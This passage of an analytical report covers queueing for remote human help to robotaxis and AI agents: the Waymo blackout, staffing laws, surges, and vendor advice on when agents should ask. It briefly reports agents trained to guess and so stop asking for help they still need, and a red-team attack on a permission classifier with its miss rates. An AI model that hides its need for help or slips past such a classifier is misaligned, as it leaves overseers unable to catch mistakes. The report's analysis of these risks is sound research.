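With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first, because A is urgent and a short delay to B does little harm. Once C joins the queue, it is better to answer B first, even though A and B haven't changed. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting for the person. If the person answers B while A's agent searches, that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C.

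Calculating the best plan exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. The researchers therefore propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which solves the problem for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. If V(i) is the expected cost of task i with the person to itself, and V(i, j) is the cost when tasks i and j share the person, the price of sharing is:

> price(i, j) = V(i, j) − V(i) − V(j)

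Suppose two agents have run out of other work, only the person can help them, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent question waits two extra periods on average. If each period of delay to that question carries a penalty of 1, the extra wait adds a penalty of 2. The policy estimates the whole group's future penalty by adding up the individual penalties and all these waiting penalties. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest combined immediate and estimated future penalty. If no search can succeed any more, the policy's penalty is never more than twice the lowest possible.

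The researchers tested it on 864 artificial groups of three or four tasks, which are small enough to calculate the true optimum.

| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | Not applicable |
| Same method without the prices | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
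| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18 to 31 per cent are measured against three fairly crude rules. Most of the improvement came from properly weighing whether to search or ask a question, since the same method without the prices did nearly as well. Coordination matters more in larger groups, and with 48 tasks the saving over the method without prices reached 12.1 per cent. Someone with three or four agents would usually gain little from coordination.

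### A test with purchasing agents

Wang and colleagues also ran a case study in which GPT-6.1 Sol, working through Codex, made purchasing decisions. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver by a deadline it hadn't been told. It could ask a manager, played by a script that always answered correctly. While it waited, it could extract the suppliers' quotes and work out the full costs. A search returned six documents, which might include the real deadline among old drafts and requirements for other purchases.

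Four agents shared the manager, and the researchers ran ten groups in each of four settings. The table shows the mean cost.

| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Without the prices | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Low | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | High | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | Low | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
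| A quarter of the time | High | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The pairwise policy had the lowest cost, or tied for the lowest, in every setting. Adding the prices made the most difference when the manager was scarce and searches were expensive, saving 11.2 per cent on average. The saving varied widely between the ten groups (a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points), so they are weak evidence by themselves, but the mathematical model predicts a similar saving of 9.4 per cent.

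The manager's availability mattered much more than the scheduling rule. Even the worst rule with a manager who was always available performed better than the best rule with one who was available a quarter of the time. A user who checks for questions more often may therefore gain more than one who installs better scheduling software.

The agents made no mistakes in this test and recognised every document that settled the deadline. In practice, records can be out of date and managers can be wrong. The model also leaves out the option of guessing and fixing the work later. The model needs estimates of how often the person is available, and when the researchers set that estimate 20 percentage points too low, the policy did slightly worse than the version without the prices.

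### Coping with too few responders

Answering urgent requests first is the cheapest remedy because it needs no extra staff. If a quarter of the requests to the lone responder at 80 per cent utilisation are urgent, always taking those next cuts their mean wait from 120 seconds to 30 but raises the mean wait for the rest to 150. The average over all requests is still 120 seconds, because the delay only shifts from urgent requests to the others. This remedy also depends on the machine correctly marking its request as urgent, which it may fail to do for the same reason that it needs help.

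A company can instead limit new work. Zoox wrote to Markey that it monitors in real time how busy its responders are and, if they are too busy, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers sessions to another centre. When responders are busy almost all the time, a modest cut in requests can shorten waits a lot. Cutting arrivals by 16 per cent would reduce the lone responder's utilisation from 95 to 80 per cent and the mean wait from 570 seconds to 120. The company loses fares, and people who wanted a ride have to wait or travel another way. The limit also takes time to work, because cars already carrying passengers can still request help.

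An agent's user can likewise run fewer agents at once, finishing less work but leaving fewer tasks half done. Wang and colleagues cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees received competing requests from several agents and built tools to sort them.

Another option is to have the machines ask for help less often when staff are short, as OpenTable can do with its customer-service agents. This is reasonable up to a point, because asking is less worthwhile when the wait is long. But the machines will then make more mistakes, and nobody may notice them until later. An operator should not relax a rule requiring permission for dangerous actions just because the person who gives permission is busy.

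A stronger AI model could also answer first and pass on to a person only the questions it can't resolve. This would help most with technical questions, since a person would still have to answer those about preferences or authority. The stronger model may also fail on the same problems as the agent that asked, as often happened in Shaikh's programming test. The operator would save human time, but no person would review the answers the stronger model gets confidently wrong.

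### Rules on staffing and response times

Governments have tried to ensure that enough people are available by setting either a ratio of responders to vehicles or a maximum response time.

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow fully autonomous taxis to run without a safety officer on board if the city government approves and there is at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. These officers must be able to take control of a vehicle, so their job is broader than a Waymo responder's. The guidelines' translators had not seen a final version by October 2025. Public comment on a separate proposal for mandatory national safety standards closed in April 2026, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026).

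An early draft of a California bill, SB 1246, also set a ratio, requiring one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. According to the California Legislature, a later draft relaxed this to one for every five. *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, quotes the bill's author, Senator Dave Cortese, complaining of "understaffed remote operators" responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time. A 1:3 rule covering Waymo's whole fleet in February would have required about 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

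Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the ratio didn't account for how often vehicles ask for help or distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. Queueing theory supports this objection, because the number of vehicles alone doesn't determine the workload. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulated Dutch trucks that people drove remotely for whole trips. Avoiding any delay took up to 0.6 drivers per truck, and 0.4 was feasible if small delays were acceptable. A 1:3 ratio, or 0.33 responders per vehicle, would be too low for that operation, but it might leave most responders idle in a fleet that only needs occasional advice.

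The final version of SB 1246 has no staffing ratio, although the summary at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) still lists one. From July 2028, manufacturers must have enough staff to respond "immediately" to all calls or incidents where someone requests support, except during wider telecommunications failures. The provision doesn't specify a response time in seconds. It is in a section on emergency phone lines, so it is unclear whether it covers the ordinary questions that cars send.

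California already has a more exact rule for responding to emergency officials. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer their calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. If officials tell a company to keep its cars away from an emergency, it must direct its fleet to do so within two minutes.

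A time limit is a better rule than a ratio because callers need a quick reply, but companies can meet it only by paying staff for idle time. Suppose ten people answer calls that take three minutes on average, and they are busy 80 per cent of the time. About 29 per cent of callers would wait longer than 30 seconds. With 15 people answering the same calls, fewer than 1 per cent would wait that long, but the staff would be busy only 53 per cent of the time. Quick replies can still be wrong, so a regulator would need to check the answers as well.

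Germany and the United Kingdom also have laws on who oversees driverless vehicles. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor who can approve a manoeuvre or switch the vehicle off remotely. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of vehicles with nobody in charge on board, and leaves much of the detail to regulations.

### When the work falls on emergency services

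If a company has too few people to deal with a stopped car, someone else may have to. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked a state regulator to reject Waymo's expansion across the city, citing a series of emergency calls about stopped driverless cars. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that these stops lasted from minutes to hours. The authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because many happened late at night and few people would think to call the emergency number about them.

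During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo doesn't pay for the time dispatchers spend on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

Staff shortages are not the only cause. In August 2025 a driverless car became stranded near a grass fire by Redwood City, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. A remote responder could handle 60 ordinary requests of 30 seconds each in that time, but a company's count of its remote staff wouldn't include the officer's work.

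SB 1246 shifts some of this work back to the companies. They will have to send a local technician when emergency officials ask for one, and report their response times to the state every quarter. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a company can be fined up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. Shorter blockages won't incur that fine, even though a few minutes can matter to an ambulance. The committee that reviewed the bill also warned that requiring companies to notify officials of fleet-wide failures could take up more of the officials' time by sending them too many messages about minor incidents.

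## When many machines ask at the same time

The usual staffing formulas assume that requests arrive independently, but a power cut, a flood or a software update can give many machines the same problem at once. Staff who normally answer within seconds can then fall far behind. The best-documented example is the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025.

### The San Francisco outage

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a responder to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

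Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a January filing to the state's utilities commission. It detected dark traffic signals from noon and says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

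Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the state's definition counts as needing outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic signals, for example when a car was stuck behind other vehicles. The total counts stops, an average of about two per car, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

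*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, because a suspension prevents new rides but doesn't free cars that are already stuck. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41. The city thinks its count is far too low, since its staff had more urgent work than recording stopped cars.

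Waymo and the city also disagree about how often emergency crews had to step in. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told the commission in January that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Waymo's filing mentions two cars that first responders moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

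The surge doesn't explain every blockage. Firefighters found a Waymo car in the way when they reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the number of requests rose.

Waymo's telephone line for first responders was overloaded too. The dispatchers spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on their 31 calls, mostly on hold. Dispatchers had also had trouble with the same line in June 2025, when they made five calls lasting 38 minutes and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Sam Cooper conceded that the company had not performed well in the outage, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A federal bill described in KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* would hold companies accountable for these hotlines.

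### How a backlog grows

If 1,000 cars request help at the same moment and 70 responders take 30 seconds over each request, the responders clear 140 requests a minute and the last car waits about seven minutes for its answer. The figure of 1,000 is an illustration, because Waymo has not published the number of requests it received in the outage.

A daily average would almost completely hide this wait. If the same responders are normally busy half the time, they answer about 100,000 requests a day with hardly any delay. The surge adds 1,000 requests that wait more than three minutes on average but raises the day's average wait by only about two seconds. A company could therefore accurately report a very short average wait for a day when its cars blocked traffic across a city.

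Seven minutes is also optimistic. If ordinary requests from other cities keep half of the responders busy, the surge takes 14 minutes to clear. Cars may also ask again at the next dark signal. If a share r of the cars that get an answer soon send another request, then:

> total answers needed = first requests / (1 − r)

If half the cars ask again each time, 1,000 requests become 2,000. If 80 per cent do, the total rises to 5,000, which would take all 70 responders about 36 minutes. If every car asks again, the queue does not clear until the power returns or the cars leave the area.

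### Was it only a shortage of people?

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, called the outage an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they had trouble. By Waymo's own timeline, it waited almost an hour after requests surged. It now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

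A few days after the outage, law professor Bryant Walker Smith considered several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, and labelled them as speculation. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected everything the responders suggested. Waymo might also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once there were too many, which could have made delays much longer than the shortage of people alone would cause.

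Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order of the answers mattered. Suppose three cars are waiting in a line at a traffic light that is out. If a responder answers the last car first, that car still can't move, and it may need to send another request by the time the road ahead clears. The responder has to free the front car first, but a system that treats each car separately can't determine that order.

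A rough calculation gives some support to the idea that the number of requests was not the only problem. Even if all 829 cars had asked at the same moment, 70 responders taking 30 seconds per request would have finished in about six minutes. Answering a request for every one of the 7,000 crossings would have taken the same staff 50 minutes, and the crossings were spread over a longer period. Delays could have lasted much longer only if requests took more than 30 seconds each, fewer responders were free, cars asked repeatedly, or the queue was badly managed. The figure of 70 dates from February 2026, so Waymo may have had fewer responders in December.

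Waymo could settle much of this by publishing its request count and waiting times. At the March hearing, Waymo told the city it had created a form of triage for operational problems, but declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity.

### Staffing for requests that arrive in batches

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) calculate how many people a remote support centre needs when requests arrive in batches. Most of their batches come from a single car. In what they call look-ahead assistance, a car that expects trouble simulates many versions of the next few moments, and a different remote worker says what it should do in each. One request creates many tasks at once. The mathematics also applies when many cars each create one task, and they mention disasters as another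 source of large batches.

Let n be the scale of the batches, so that doubling n doubles their average size, and let the number of responders be c × n. The researchers prove that, as n grows, the number of tasks in the system divided by n behaves like the water level in a reservoir. It jumps when a batch arrives and then drains steadily as people finish the tasks. With unlimited responders and an empty system at the start, the level at time t is:

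> level(t) = sum over past batches of M × G(t − a)

Here, a is the time a batch arrived, M is its size relative to n, and G(x) is the chance that a task takes longer than x. The researchers use this simpler case to analyse a centre with limited staff. They then look for a value of c that keeps the chance that a new batch will exceed the centre's capacity below a chosen limit, such as 1 per cent.

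For large batches, the required value of c hardly depends on n. If batches double in size, a centre therefore needs about twice as many responders to stay equally reliable.

A standard result from queueing theory shows how much batches matter even when the total work stays the same. Suppose the work would keep A responders busy on average if there were always enough of them. If requests come in random batches of n and handling times vary a lot, the standard deviation of the number needed is:

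> √(A × (n + 1) / 2)

If an average of 35 responders are busy, the standard deviation of that number is about 6 when requests arrive one at a time and about 42 when they arrive in batches of 100. A staff of 70 would almost always be enough for single requests but could never start on a whole batch of 100 at once.

A larger fleet can manage with fewer responders per car on an ordinary day, but not during a surge, which matters for Waymo's planned growth. Suppose a single event makes a tenth of the fleet ask for help. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, that is 300 requests, which 70 responders could clear in about two minutes. In a fleet of 20,000, it is 2,000 requests, and the same staff would need 14 minutes. To keep the time at two minutes, Waymo would need about 467 responders, the same ratio of people to cars as in the smaller fleet.

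A power cut in one city affects only the cars there, while Waymo can draw responders from the pool that serves every city. As Waymo expands to more cities, the share of its fleet that one local event can stop should fall. However, a fault in the software that all the cars use could affect every city at once.

Daw and colleagues still conclude that remote support needs far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car, but their result supports planning for the largest likely batch of requests. San Francisco has similarly asked state regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and to make companies test those plans with public agencies.

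### A city where every car needs a remote driver

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, considers a much larger surge. He imagines a future in which all American driving is automated and a government wants to stop travel across a city in an emergency like the 2013 search for the Boston Marathon bomber, when authorities asked residents to stay indoors. The government might jam wireless signals, mark roads as closed on cars' digital maps, or put out traffic cones. Passengers might have no steering wheel, so only a remote driver could get a car moving.

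Goodall cites an earlier estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes each car needs help once every 397 hours and each request takes five minutes. But on average, about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If they all needed a remote driver at once, the entire national staff could serve fewer than one in seven of them.

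The numbers depend on some doubtful assumptions. The rate of one request every 397 hours is how often Waymo's test cars disengaged their automated driving in California in 2018, not how often a driverless car asks for advice today. The 147,000 is a yearly average, so a weekday afternoon would probably be worse. The staff figure also includes people who are off duty. Goodall's inputs imply that only about 2,400 operators would be busy at an average moment, so the shortage could be much greater than the comparison suggests.

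If every car needed only a five-minute answer, 19,072 people on duty could handle 147,000 requests in about 39 minutes. But in a lockdown, a remote driver might have to drive each car for its whole trip. The authorities might also forbid remote driving, and if they jammed wireless signals, remote drivers could not help, however many there were.

### Surges, lost connections and gridlock

A street full of stopped robotaxis looks much the same whatever stopped them, but the remedies differ.

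| Cause | What goes wrong | Would more responders help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge of requests | Requests arrive faster than people can answer | Yes | Fewer questions, or one answer for many cars |
| Lost connection | Requests or answers don't get through | No | A backup link, or cars that can clear the road unaided |
| Gridlock | The car has nowhere to go | Very little | Keeping cars out of the area |

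In the December outage, the evidence for a surge in requests is strongest because Waymo has repeatedly described one. Lost connections may have made it worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks and that several experts suspected the cars had lost contact with their responders. A Waymo spokesperson also blamed some of the delays on the outage's effect on "local connectivity", according to LightSource's *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout*, a repost of a press story. Waymo's January filing attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests, and its account of the stops doesn't mention connections.

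The stall of 4 July 2026 is harder to classify. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for a fireworks display, and the Golden Gate Bridge was closed. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Waymo blamed extreme traffic congestion. Many people nearby said they had lost phone service, so the cars may have lost their connections too.

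Figures from Uber partly support Waymo's explanation. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that at 9 p.m., 66 per cent of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less, which Uber treats as gridlock, so human drivers were stuck too. But Uber, which competes with Waymo, argued that stalled Waymo cars had caused much of the gridlock by blocking a few important roads. Mayor Daniel Lurie took a similar view in a letter to the state, quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). He wrote that the cars were struggling even before the fireworks began and eventually brought traffic "to a standstill".

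Koopman mentioned both lost communications and a shortage of responders, saying that if 100 cars got stuck at once, there would not be enough people to free them all. This is true only if each car needs a lot of attention. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 responders would finish 100 requests in a minute, but if each took ten minutes, the last 30 cars would wait ten minutes for help to start and another ten for it to finish. Waymo has not said how many requests it received that night, so there is no direct evidence of a surge.

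The three causes can also lead to one another. Cars that stop to wait for an answer create gridlock, and a crowd stuck in traffic can overload the phone network that the cars rely on. Even moving the cars by hand may fail. In his letter, Lurie cited reports that the manual override for public safety crews "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

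In November 2026 Waymo acted earlier: it tracked an approaching storm, reduced its Bay Area fleet in advance, and paused service at around 11 a.m. when streets flooded, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At least two cars still got into trouble on flooded streets, and one blocked an intersection. With fewer cars on the road, fewer could get stuck or ask for help at the same time. Reducing the fleet in advance only works for events a company can predict, which rules out earthquakes and most power cuts.

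### Could AI agents all ask at once?

AI agents have even more in common with each other than robotaxis do. Thousands of them may run on the same model, use the same online services and receive an update on the same day. There seems to be no well-documented public case of many agents flooding people with the same question, so the risk has to be judged from how agents work.

A shared tool is the most likely cause of many agents asking for help at once. Suppose an online accounting service starts requiring a tax number on every invoice. Each agent that tries to file an invoice that morning will get the same error, and many will ask their users for the number. An expired password or a new security check could have the same effect.

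A model update could also cause a surge by changing when agents ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured escalation thresholds that differ so much between models that an agent 70 per cent sure of an action would go ahead on one model and ask on another. If a company switched all its agents from the first model to the second overnight, the number of questions could jump even though the work had not changed. These questions would be about many different things, so no single answer would clear them.

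Shared software can also make machines fail together without asking for help. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, mentions a glitch that led Waymo cars in San Antonio to drive into deeply flooded streets. Agents running on one model may similarly all misread the same instruction, and a company that watches only for a rise in questions would miss the error.

### One support desk or a thousand users

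The effect of a surge depends on where the questions go. Suppose 1,000 agents ask about the tax number, and each question takes two minutes to answer. If all the questions go to a support desk with five people, the desk needs six hours and 40 minutes to answer them. If each question goes to a different user, none has to wait behind another, and a user who is available can reply in two minutes.

The total work is about 33 hours in both cases. Managers will notice if it all arrives at one desk, but it is easy to overlook when 1,000 people each do two minutes of it. This may be one reason no such surge has been reported. A surge would also be hard to see in published rates, such as questions per turn, that average over weeks or months.

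The support desk has a big advantage because its staff would recognise the pattern after a few identical questions, and could then find out what had changed and deal with the rest together. A thousand separate users would each have to work it out alone. Some would enter the wrong number, and others would call the accounting service, causing a surge there too. The agent's developer or the service is best placed to spot the problem, but only if it monitors what agents are asking.

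An agent that has paused in a safe state can usually wait six hours with little damage, unless all 1,000 invoices are due that afternoon. But agents can block each other as the robotaxis did, so the desk should first answer any agent that holds a lock on a shared database.

### One answer for every machine

Waymo's main fix for the December problem was to let staff mark a region as having a blackout and send that information to the cars there before they ask for help. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One decision by staff replaces hundreds or thousands of separate requests, so no queue forms.

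The drawback is that a wrong answer also reaches every machine. Suppose responders are wrong 2 per cent of the time. If they answer 1,000 requests separately and their mistakes are independent, about 20 cars get a wrong answer. If one responder answers for all 1,000, there is a 2 per cent chance that every car gets a wrong answer, and otherwise none does. The average is 20 either way, but 1,000 cars making the same mistake in one city would probably do far more than 50 times as much harm as 20, because traffic can usually get around a few stopped cars.

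A company can reduce this risk by spending more time on the shared answer. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 separate answers take more than eight hours of work. Five specialists could discuss a single answer for ten minutes, which is less than one hour of work in total. If the discussion cut the chance of a mistake to 0.2 per cent, the average number of wrong answers would fall from 20 to 2.

At Waymo, the wrong answer about the Austin school bus let one car proceed, whereas the faulty software release of August 2025 affected cars across the fleet.

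A shared answer is also safer if it gives the machine information instead of an order. Waymo says the blackout marking gives its cars more context, which suggests that each car still judges its own intersection. This matters because, according to Waymo, police had to direct traffic at some intersections during the outage, and a car that treated one of those as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signals. Cars should therefore still be able to ask about anything that doesn't fit the shared answer. The marking also needs to end when the power comes back.

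It is unclear how much safety the confirmations added. Waymo says it introduced them out of caution in its early days, but it has not published how often responders told cars to go or to wait. Removing the question loses little if responders almost always told cars to go, but the shared answer removes a useful check if they often told cars to wait.

For agents, a shared answer works best when the question is about a fact. The accounting service could tell all the agents at once that it now requires a tax number, but each business has its own number, which its agent would still have to find or ask for. Preferences also differ between users. If 1,000 shops' agents ask which time zone to use for a sales report, the questions look identical but need different answers, so software that groups them and gives one answer would get many wrong. One person can give permission for many agents only if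 they have authority over all of them, as an employer might for agents working on its own systems.

Whoever can send the shared answer can also influence many machines at once. Goodall's lockdown relies on the same kind of channel, since a false road closure on a digital map could stop every car that uses the map. An intruder who could tell 1,000 agents that a folder was safe to delete would not need to break into each one.

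A company can try a shared answer on a few machines before sending it to the rest. If a wrong answer always causes a problem, a trial with ten agents limits the damage to those ten. But if it causes a problem in only 1 per cent of cases, there is a 90 per cent chance that ten agents will show no problem, and still a 37 per cent chance with 100. A trial also works only if mistakes appear quickly. A stopped car is obvious within minutes, but a wrong tax number might not be noticed until the accounts are due.

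## Commercial and training pressure to ask less

A car or an agent may ask for help less often because it has become better at its job, because its operator has increased the penalty for asking, or because its training rewarded guessing. Only in the first case does it necessarily need less help.

### Three reasons for a falling rate

The earlier example of a slow, fallible responder shows how the three differ. In it, a wrong action carries a penalty of 100, and asking carries an average penalty of 25, including 5 for the question itself. An agent that is 70 per cent likely to be right should ask, because acting alone carries an average penalty of 30. Any of the changes in this table makes the agent stop asking.

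| What changed | Agent's chance of being right | Real penalty for asking | Penalty for acting | Better to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent became more competent | 85% | 25 | 15 | Yes |
| Responders became busier, so a question costs 15 instead of 5 | 70% | 35 | 30 | Yes |
| The operator told the agent to treat questions as costly, though they aren't | 70% | 25 | 30 | No |
| Training rewarded guessing | 70% | 25 | 30 | No |

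A higher price for human help can be a good reason to ask less if it reflects a real cost, but not if the operator counts the wages it saves and leaves out the harm that mistakes cause other people.

An experiment could show whether an agent asks less because it has become more competent or for one of the other two reasons. A tester would collect tasks on which the old version asked a question and the new version doesn't, then run the new version on each task with and without the answer. If the answer makes no difference, the new version has learned to manage without it. If the answer improves the results, the new version still needs help but has stopped asking for it.

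To find out whether an agent asks less because of the operator's price or its training, the tester could remove the operator's instructions and tell the agent that questions are free. If the agent starts asking again, the operator's price was suppressing its questions. If it doesn't, training is the more likely cause, although DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that some models respond poorly to stated costs. The developer could also compare copies of the model from before and after each stage of training, which outsiders usually can't do.

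A robotaxi company could run an equivalent test by showing responders recordings of scenes that the car handled without asking and comparing their answers with what the car did. Neither robotaxi companies nor AI developers appear to have published tests like these.

### OpenAI's advice on when agents should ask

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models write system prompts, which are standing instructions for how the model should behave. OpenAI publishes guides with sample wording for these prompts, and the guides show what OpenAI expects customers to want.

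In its 2025 guide to GPT-5, OpenAI offers wording for developers who want fewer clarification questions. The wording includes "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty" and tells the model to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and record the assumption for the user to read afterwards. OpenAI justifies this by saying that the model can always adjust later, but a payment can't be adjusted later the way a draft can.

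The same guide addresses that problem by recommending different thresholds for different tools. A shopping agent should ask about a payment if it has even slight doubt, but about a search only if it has a great deal. A coding agent should ask more readily before deleting a file than before searching for text. This is the threshold formula in words, with the harm from a wrong action varying by tool.

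OpenAI also reports that Cursor, a code editor that tested GPT-5 early, found that the model sometimes stopped to ask for clarification or next steps, which caused friction on longer tasks. Cursor therefore told the model that users would see its edits as proposals they could reject, and that it should almost never ask whether to proceed with a plan. The user still makes a decision, but after the model has done the work.

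In a later troubleshooting guide, OpenAI called GPT-5 "overly deferential" and repeated the wording against stopping. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) uses stronger wording, telling the model to be "extremely biased for action". If a user asks whether to make a change and the model thinks the answer is yes, it should make the change. But another sample prompt in that guide forbids the model to guess the name or time for a restaurant booking and has it ask for whichever is missing. A third has the model confirm the product and price with the user before ordering a replacement.

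The next guides put more conditions on asking. In *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, Singh and Okcular (2025) suggest that when a request is ambiguous, the model should either ask one to three precise questions or set out two or three interpretations with their assumptions. For web research, they recommend that the model ask no clarifying questions and instead cover every plausible meaning. That works for a written report, because readers can skip the parts they don't need, but an agent booking a restaurant table has to choose one evening.

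OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends asking only when the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. It also advises developers against using words such as "never" for matters of judgement, including when to ask for clarification. OpenAI's earlier suggested wording for GPT-5 conflicts with this advice.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* focuses on when the model needs permission. Its sample policy lets the model edit files and run tests within the task without asking, but requires confirmation for purchases, destructive actions, changes to outside systems and any large expansion of the task. OpenAI warns that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can make the model seek approval for safe actions too.

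According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions, because OpenAI designed it to be a better collaborator. OpenAI adds that Astra may therefore stop when a user expects it to continue, and suggests wording to make this less likely. One suggested instruction is for the model to finish all the work it is already authorised to do before asking anything, so that the user approves a finished result.

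This advice suits permission requests, because someone deciding whether to publish a website can judge the finished site better than a plan for it. The advice suits questions about the goal less well, because Gulati and colleagues found that late answers to such questions can lose most of their value. An agent that builds the whole website before asking who the site is for may have to start again.

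Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reported the newest guide on 18 November. In that guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the sample wording allows the model to stop for clarification in four cases:

- the scope of the task changes significantly
- the model can't continue
- the user has a decision to make
- the next action is destructive or irreversible

Otherwise the model should make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. OpenAI also describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Less time is then lost waiting, so under the formula the model should ask more readily.

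Over about a year, OpenAI's wording moved from a near-total ban on questions towards a list of good reasons to ask them, though most of the advice is still about getting the model to stop less. OpenAI's account of Astra also suggests that training and price can push in opposite directions, since OpenAI made the model ask more while telling developers how to make it ask less. The guides are weak evidence of what agents do, because developers may ignore the sample wording, and OpenAI gives no figures for how many questions that wording removes or how many mistakes it adds.

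### Auto mode as the default

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. Because this is a default setting, it also affects users who never read a guide. Large organisations initially had to opt in. In October Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

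Anthropic cited both safety and productivity. It argued that people approve permission requests out of habit and that, in its experiment, the classifier had caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. It also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier with artificial examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic said these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

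The productivity argument for auto mode is that Claude can work longer without interruption. In organisations that adopted auto mode, the people who used it submitted about 25 per cent more pull requests. Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned people to auto mode at random, so the most productive developers may have been the most likely to switch it on. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the extra ones.

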